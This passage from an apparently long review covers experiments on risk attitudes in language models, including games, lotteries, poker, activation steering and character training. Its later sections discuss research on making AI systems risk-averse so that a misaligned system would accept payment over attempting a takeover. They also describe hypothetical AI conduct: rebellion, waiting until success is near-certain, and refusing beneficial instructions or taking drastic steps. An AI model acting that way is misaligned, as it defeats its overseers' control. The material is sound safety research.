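With a ladder of sure amounts, the experimenter doesn't have to guess the right payoffs. The stag could be worth 50 points and the hares 11, 13, 15 and so on up to 49. For a model that puts p at 0.8, the hunt's certainty equivalent is 50 × 0.8^(1/(1-r)). A cautious model (r = 0.5) switches to the hare between 31 and 33 points, a neutral one between 39 and 41, and a bold one (r = -0.5) between 43 and 45. With the original ratio of 5 to 1, all three would have given the same answer. However, the ladder doesn't separate belief from attitude, because a neutral model that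 puts p at 0.64 also switches between 31 and 33.

Asking the model to name a price is quicker than using a ladder, but it may yield a different risk attitude. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 both have an expected value of $8. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often choose the gamble with the likelier prize in such pairs but ask a higher selling price for the gamble with the larger prize. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 do the same. Over 28 pairs of gambles, their choices and prices disagreed 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. In about four fifths of these disagreements, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people do. Random answers would produce this pattern and its reverse equally often.

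No single r can explain this, because an agent that prefers the safer gamble should also price it higher. A general tendency to overprice what one owns can't explain it either, since that would raise both prices. One possibility is that a question about money draws attention to the size of the prize, while a question about choice draws attention to the odds. Whatever the reason, a model would look cautious when it chooses between gambles and bold when it prices them. If a study used choices before an instruction and prices after it, the change in format could produce a shift that looks like an effect of the instruction.

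### Nine locations instead of two animals

Offering graded actions is another way to let a shift show. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, a study from the California Institute of Technology, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B forage at one of nine locations. Location 1 paid 1 point, location 2 paid 4 and so on up to 81 at location 9, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations. Each attack lost the model 10 points. The prompt didn't give the chance of an attack, so the model had to learn it over 120 rounds. In this part of the study the model played alone, so its choices didn't depend on whether a partner would join.

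The researchers wrote eight persona texts about risk, none of which mentioned the foraging task, and tested each on 50 simulated players. From each player's choices they estimated θ, which plays the same role as 1 - r, so a value below 1 means risk aversion. They kept three of the eight texts for the main experiment.

| Persona | What the text describes | θ | Mean location |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Averse" | Choosing the highest average payoff and weighing gain and loss evenly | 0.33 | 3.11 |
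| "Neutral" | Weighing risk and safety about equally | 0.70 | 4.45 |
| "Risky" | Seeing risk as worthwhile and leaning towards the bolder option | 1.40 | 7.18 |

The nine locations show differences that a choice between two options might have hidden. Human players averaged 4.94, and the model without a persona averaged 4.26. From that baseline, two of the personas moved the model in opposite directions by clearly different amounts, while the "neutral" text hardly moved it.

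But a graded scale didn't prevent a floor effect. With the two most cautious texts, every player stayed at location 1 in every round, even though one of the texts only told the model to "lean toward the safer option". Okada and colleagues dropped both texts. The players given them earned at most 1 point a round, whereas players with the "averse" persona averaged 7.7. Because the most cautious players never left location 1, they also never learned how dangerous the other locations were. If the prompt had stated the chance of an attack, the experimenter could have seen whether the players were that cautious or only uninformed.

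The labels are misleading too. The text behind the "averse" persona is close to a definition of risk neutrality, but it made the model strongly risk-averse. The researchers named the personas after the behaviour they produced. That is fine for creating varied players, but it means the result isn't evidence that the model follows a written attitude accurately. At the bold end, three different texts produced a θ between 1.40 and 1.46, close to the fitting procedure's upper limit of 1.5. So changes in wording still shifted risk-taking in a few large steps, even with nine answers available.

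The stag hunt could also have graded actions. Blue might divide 100 minutes between the animals. Each minute on the stag would be worth 0.05 points if Purple joins, and each minute on the hare would be worth 0.01 points. If p is 0.8, a neutral hunter spends all 100 minutes on the stag, one with r = 0.5 spends 98, one with r = 1 spends 75, and one with r = 2 spends about 38. This format separates strong degrees of caution well, whereas the one-word version records them all as "Hare", but it can't separate neutral from bold hunters because both spend all their time on the stag.

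Single moves across the grid could also provide a graded measure with suitable layouts. If Blue started in the centre instead of a corner, with the animals on opposite sides, its first step would show which animal it was heading for. If Purple then moved slowly, the experimenter could count how many steps Blue took towards the stag before turning back.

The program should show the new positions after every move, as the original did. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models predicted the state of a grid after a series of events, and their mistakes grew with the length of the series. After 16 events, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong grids differed from the right one in at most five cells, but errors that small were uncommon after 64 events. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 solved 66% of box-pushing puzzles presented as text when it had to give the whole plan at once, and 85% when it saw the updated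 board after at most three moves.

### A redesign that changes one factor at a time

The new experiment would keep the four distances and add the missing rule that a player who goes for the stag alone gets 0 points. The experimenter would test every layout under three conditions: no instruction, "You are risk averse" and "You are risk seeking". They would record choice probabilities where possible, and otherwise collect 50 answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.

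A sensible first test has no real partner. Instead, the prompt states the probability that Purple joins and keeps the payoffs of 5 and 1. Three probabilities are enough to give each attitude a different pattern of answers and to detect a model that only repeats the label.

| Attitude | Purple joins with 15% | Purple joins with 30% | Purple is certain to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (r = 0.5) | Hare | Hare | Stag |
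| Neutral | Hare | Stag | Stag |
| Bold (r = -0.5) | Stag | Stag | Stag |

In the last column, hare gives a certain 1 point and the other choice gives a certain 5, so no risk attitude justifies choosing hare. A model that answers "Hare" there after "You are risk averse" is associating the instruction with the word "Hare" rather than comparing the payoffs. If the instructions change neither the answers nor the choice probabilities at 15% and 30%, a larger grid is unlikely to help, and it makes more sense to examine the wording of the instruction.

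If the model responds, the experimenter restores Purple's decision in the next stage and uses 60 layouts instead of 15, spread evenly over short and long distances. The experimenter also asks in a separate prompt how likely Purple is to join. Each version below differs in one respect from the version it is compared with.

| Version | The one change | Compare with | What a larger effect of the instruction would suggest |
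|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (stag 5, hare 1, failed hunt 0) | | |
| B | Stag worth 2 | A | The old payoffs hid the shift |
| C | Stag worth 7 and hare worth 5 | A | The model trusts Purple too much for A or B to work |
| D | Purple gives up with a 5% chance at each step | A | The model needed a reason to care about distance |
| E | Distances of up to 18 steps | D | Longer walks make the hunt risky enough |
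| F | The sentence "The grid is 10 by 10" | A | The model reacts to the mention of size, since the distances are the same |
| G | A text map instead of the four distances | A | Reading the layout matters, and errors need checking |

With three instructions and 60 layouts, the seven versions need 1,260 prompts. Version G needs a control question about the distances, so the experimenter can set aside layouts that the model misreads. Version E should keep the distances as numbers for the same reason.

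The experimenter can then repeat version A with a stag worth 50 points and the 20 hare values from 11 to 49, which changes only the answer format and the payoff scale. With ten layouts and three instructions, this adds 600 prompts. New animal names and new phrasings of the instruction belong in separate runs, because either could change what the model expects Purple to do.

Varying one factor at a time can miss changes that have an effect only in combination. Longer distances, for example, probably matter only once Purple can give up, so version E is compared with D rather than A. The calculation predicts one other useful combination, a stag worth 2 with the 5% chance of giving up, which should separate a cautious hunter from a neutral one at 7 and 8 steps on the original 5 by 5 grid.

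## Whether a prompted attitude carries over, and how training compares

Even if "You are risk averse" works in a redesigned stag hunt, the same sentence might not make the model cautious with investments or patients. Few studies have tested one instruction across several tasks. Researchers know more about default attitudes, which models show when the prompt doesn't assign one. These are a useful starting point because a model without a stable default attitude might not keep a prompted one either.

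### Separating perceived danger from the response to it

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models and 100 people on three tasks: flying a drone, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and dividing money among investments. In each task, the models and people rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive.

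A model's choice depends on how much danger it perceives and on its attitude to risk, and having both numbers helps separate the two. If two models avoid the same route, but one rates its danger at 80 and the other at 30, the second is more cautious because less perceived danger was enough to put it off. Sun and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's average decision at every level of rated danger and used the area under the curve to measure risk attitude. The slope shows how quickly the model becomes cautious as rated danger rises.

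The drone task uses a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns. The drone starts at the left edge and has to reach the right edge before its battery runs out. Walls block some cells. A hidden wind can push the drone up to three cells per step, so the model has to infer the wind from where the drone ends up. The researchers counted moves up or down in the wind as cautious corrections and moves to the right as aggressive progress.

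This is a questionable measure of caution. If the wind is horizontal, as the appendix describes it, moving up or down would not undo it. A model that was only steering around a wall could also count as cautious. The danger rating came after the flight, so a crash could raise the rating of a danger that the model had not detected while flying.

Still, five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. If the orders were random, the chance of five given models doing this would be 1 in 14,400. Sun and colleagues chose to leave out the sixth model, Grok 4, after seeing the results, but allowing for the option to drop any of the six raises the chance to at most 1 in 2,400. Grok 4 was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. It was also inconsistent within the triage task, where it made its most common decision only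 66% of the time at similar danger ratings, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time.

The models' ranking by slope did not hold across tasks in the same way. Results from one task could therefore predict which of two models would be bolder in another, but not how strongly either would react as the danger grew.

Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people, and suggested that training pushes models towards an average. But six models would usually cover a narrower range than 100 people even if both groups came from the same population, so the finding is weak evidence for that effect of training.

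These results all concern default attitudes, but the same method would suit a prompted one. An experimenter could collect danger ratings and decisions with and without the instruction "You are risk averse". If the ratings rose, the instruction would have changed the model's perception of danger, and if the decisions changed at the same rating, it would have changed the model's response to danger. In a stag hunt, asking the model how likely its partner is to join similarly helps separate its expectations from its willingness to take the risk.

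### Poker with rising compulsory bets

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet everything they have. They recorded how often each model chose to put money into a hand and how often it raised in the first round of betting. They did not assign the models a risk attitude either.

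When six copies of the same model played each other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro joined about 18% to 23% of hands and GPT-5.4 about 45%. The researchers then seated six different models at one table. Four of them played much as before, but GPT-5.4 joined even more hands and Gemini even fewer. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands at these tables and Gemini 8%, though these figures don't include how much each model lost in the hands it didn't win.

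Rong and colleagues made poker hands more expensive to play by increasing the big blind, a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards, from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200. Every player still started with 1,000 chips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reacted most, joining about 5 percentage points fewer hands with each increase. GPT-5.4 mainly cut its raises, and Gemini hardly changed. Gemini joined few hands to begin with, so it had less room to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek started from a similar level and dropped by about 4 points per increase.

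Joining fewer hands doesn't necessarily show caution, because players who fold still pay the blinds. If the small blind is half the big one, a player who always folds loses 15 chips each time the deal goes around the table at the lowest blind level and 300 at the highest. GPT-5.4 may also have joined more hands at the mixed tables because it expected cautious opponents to fold. As in the stag hunt, the decision to join depends on beliefs about other players as well as on risk attitude.

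A model's caution can also change with the stakes even when the ranking stays stable. Mikaelson and colleagues give the example of a fund manager who tests a model on a small sum before letting it manage the whole portfolio. The leading models in their benchmark gave up a larger share of expected value at higher stakes, so such a model would look bolder in the test than it would be with the full portfolio.

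### A steering direction learned from gambles

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived a direction for activation steering from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own choices. Activation steering therefore doesn't need a ready-made feature like the one for caution that Chen and colleagues used to shift choices smoothly.

They first asked the model to choose between two gambles, each with some chance of $0, $50 and $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. Gambles that the model likes survive longer in this process. If π measures how much the model likes a gamble, and it chooses X over Y with probability

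π(X)/(π(X) + π(Y)),

then in the long run the process spends time on each gamble in proportion to π. A model that likes X three times as much as Y will choose X 75% of the time, and X will be the current gamble three times as often. The technique is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of mapping a distribution by taking many linked samples.

The researchers then showed the model each gamble by itself, asked for one word on how appealing it was, and recorded the model's internal state. They fit a regression to predict the preference scores from the numbers in that state, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Those weights are the steering direction, d in the earlier formula.

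For comparison, they built one direction from the highest price the model would pay for each gamble, and another from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety". They tested all three on four choices, including a sure $3,000 against an 80% chance of $4,000, and the same choice with losses. The direction built from word lists had little effect. The two directions based on the model's behaviour moved its choices towards the gamble when added and towards the sure option when subtracted.

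The directions also affected tasks without gambles. Gemma rated the riskiness of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, and the direction based on its choices shifted those ratings more than the other two. This suggests a direction learned from gambles can carry over to other judgements about risk. However, the researchers picked the most responsive layer separately for each task. For the choice-based direction, this was layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings, so they did not show that a single setting changes both.

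Whether the direction represents risk is also unclear. Anyone would prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, because the first pays more on average. A direction that predicts preference may partly represent how attractive a gamble looks. Adding it would then favour gambles over sure sums however risky the gambles were, like the fixed push c in the earlier choice rule. The earlier test for a risk-seeking label, a sure $50 against an even chance of $40 or nothing, would also check for this.

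### Why some researchers want risk-averse AI systems

Much of the work on training models to be cautious has a safety motive. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill set out the argument in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). They imagine a misaligned future AI system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, that believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it is risk-neutral, only an offer of more than half the universe's resources would persuade it not to try.

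A risk-averse system would settle for much less. Thornley and MacAskill recommend the CARA utility described earlier, with 1 added so that having nothing is worth 0:

u(w) = 1 - exp(-0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars. Utility can't exceed 1 however large w becomes, so a 50% chance of everything is worth 0.5. Suppose the system also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars for cooperating. It will cooperate if

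0.51 × (1 - exp(-0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires a payment of about $394. As a continuing wage, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

The kind of risk aversion matters. A system with CRRA utility and r = 0.5 would value a 50% chance of the universe as much as a guaranteed quarter of it, so a small wage wouldn't persuade it to cooperate. Even with CARA, the deal fails if the system thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. At a 60% chance of success and a 51% chance of payment, cooperation can never be worth more than 0.51 of the maximum utility, whatever the sum.

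Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because an extremely cautious system would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. The aim is therefore moderate caution, which is harder to train than a general preference for whatever looks safe.

### From small gambles to astronomical ones

Nobody can safely offer an AI system a real chance of world domination during training, so the caution it learns on small gambles has to carry over to large ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Each test included an option representing cooperation, with a good chance of a smaller prize, and one representing rebellion, with a lower chance of an enormous prize.

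| Method | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No intervention | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Tie training is supervised fine-tuning in which some questions have two or more equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. But even with the best methods, the models still chose rebellion about three times in ten, and the researchers conclude that the models' caution is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

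The jump in stakes may be less demanding than it sounds. Under the target formula, $1,000 has a utility of 0.99995 out of 1, so all larger prizes are worth practically the same. At high stakes, the right answer is therefore usually the option with the smaller chance of a bad outcome. A model could learn that rule without learning the intended degree of risk aversion. It would then cooperate as hoped in these tests but might turn down good bets in others.

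### Prompting a character and training it in

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses the same benchmark to compare training with prompting. The character descriptions mentioned earlier are lists of 8 to 13 statements, which the researchers call constitutions. They wrote twelve versions, and put a constitution in the system prompt or trained the model to behave as if it were there.

During training, the model answers open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, without the constitution in its prompt. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt then computes the probability of each word in the answer. Training makes a word more likely if the prompted copy gives it a higher probability than the unprompted model does, and less likely if the copy gives it a lower one. None of the 960 questions contains a lettered menu of gambles, so the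 model isn't trained on the benchmark's format.

The table shows the percentage of choices that match the target formula. The number before each slash is for the usual menus of gambles at medium to astronomical stakes. The number after it is the average for four new formats: a choice buried in a longer piece of work, a choice made through a software command, odds given in words, and a budget to divide.

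| Model | No intervention | Prompt | Character training | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 / 55 | 85 / 82 | 54 / 89 | 69 / 55 | 52 / 57 | 47 / 52 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 / 47 | 87 / 73 | 86 / 77 | 66 / 85 | 59 / 83 | 11 / 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 / 28 | 86 / 92 | 39 / 95 | 19 / 46 | 16 / 50 | 43 / 49 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 / 53 | 88 / 84 | 91 / 75 | 47 / 63 | 89 / 83 | 13 / 51 |

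Character training has a small advantage in the comparison, because the researchers chose the best of twelve constitutions for each model by its score on the menus, while the other training methods had one run each.

The prompt column is the most direct evidence in these studies that a prompted attitude can carry over. The same constitution made all four models more cautious in both kinds of test, and a risk-seeking version reduced cautious choices on the menus to about 2% or less. But the constitution is long, contains a formula and tells the model to write out its calculation, so a four-word instruction might carry over less well. Every test was also some form of gamble, and none depended on a partner's decision.

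The trained Qwen models did poorly on the menus but better than any other method in the new formats. The test instructions may explain the difference. On the menus, the researchers told the models to think briefly and not to explain their calculations. The new formats did not have these restrictions, and on the budget questions the trained Qwen models typically wrote more than 2,000 tokens before answering.

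Here too, questionnaire answers were a poor guide to choices. After character training, Qwen3.8-27B gave the risk-averse answer to 97% of yes-or-no statements about its attitude, up from 53%, but it made the cautious choice on only 39% of the menus. After DPO, it gave the risk-averse answer to only 55% of the statements but made the cautious choice slightly more often, on 43% of the menus.

Caution also carried over unevenly between resources. In Gemma-4-31B, character training raised the share of choices that matched the formula from 23% to 81% when the model was gambling with its own computing time. With human lives at stake, the share stayed at 15%, and with a user's money it rose only from 21% to 26%. The constitution limits the model's caution to its own resources, not other people's. The low figure for users' money may therefore mean that the model followed the constitution, although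 the benchmark counts this as a failure.

### Objections to relying on risk aversion

The benchmark results concern imaginary money. Holt and Laury's subjects became much more cautious at high stakes only when the money was real, so answers about hypothetical money may not predict what a system would do with real power. Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest paying AI systems real money or computing time during training and letting them spend it, subject to safety checks. This would make the gambles real, but the stakes would still be tiny compared with those of an attempt to take over the world.

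The argument also depends on a system having goals stable enough to bargain over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent those goals are, if at all. The evidence from gambles is also mixed. Sun and colleagues' rankings suggest some stability, but the trained Qwen model was cautious in one format and bold in another, which would make it hard to predict in a deal.

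A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk-averse systems would remove warning shots. A risk-neutral system might attempt a takeover early, fail and alert everyone to the danger, while a risk-averse one would wait until it was almost sure to win. The reply was that a system could reveal its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would warn people without the damage. The confession might convince fewer people than a takeover attempt caught in progress, since the system would have been paid to make it.

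Extreme concern about bad outcomes could also make a system disobedient. Suppose a risk-averse system cares only about human welfare, and someone asks it to do something very beneficial that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe. It might refuse, or take drastic steps to prevent the catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment would often make obedience worthwhile, because the system could use the money to soften the catastrophe if it happened. They concede that this doesn't solve the problem when an instruction multiplies a very low risk many times, so they advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without limits.

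Outsiders might also try to buy the system's cooperation. But a risk-averse system that trusts its developers slightly more than it trusts a stranger would prefer the developers' $394 to the stranger's offer of the whole universe.

### Cost, precision and side effects

Prompting takes the fewest resources and works on models whose internals aren't public. But it adds text to every request and gives no protection if someone removes it, so it suits simulated players but is a poor safeguard against a misaligned system. Steering requires access to the model's internals and a search for the right layer, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training takes the most resources at the start, but the attitude then persists without a prompt. Each character-training run used about 24 to 31 million tokens of the model's own answers.

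Training can also change a model's attitude abruptly. With the best constitution for Gemma-4-12B, the share of cautious choices on the menus rose from 20% after 4 million tokens to 83% after 8 million. A developer who wanted an attitude halfway between would have had to stop training between those two points.

How closely a model follows the target formula depends on the model as much as on the method. After character training, Gemma-4-31B had the highest score on the menus, but it rejected all 64 gambles in a set where the formula favoured accepting. With the same constitution in its prompt and no training, it took all 64. The trained version typically answered such questions without calculating, so it may have learned to prefer safety in general. Even with the prompt, the smaller Gemma-4-12B took only 58% of these gambles. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models to a target utility function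 and got a close match on new gambles, but those gambles resembled the training questions.

The character study shows the side effects of training most clearly. All four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. In Qwen3.8-27B, such answers rose from 33% to an average of 72% across the twelve constitutions. Training on a constitution about a small-town mineral museum, which never mentions risk, raised them to 53%, so part of the change probably comes from the training procedure itself. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed. Prompts have side effects too, as when Gemma chose the less valuable of two equally risky projects. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether their steering damaged unrelated abilities.

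No study has compared prompting, steering and training on the same task. Chen and colleagues compared prompting with steering, Zhang and colleagues compared steering with training, and the character study compared prompting with training. These studies used different models, so their results can't simply be combined. Before any intervention, Qwen3-8B made the cautious choice at astronomical stakes about 2% of the time, compared with 41% for Qwen3.5-9B.
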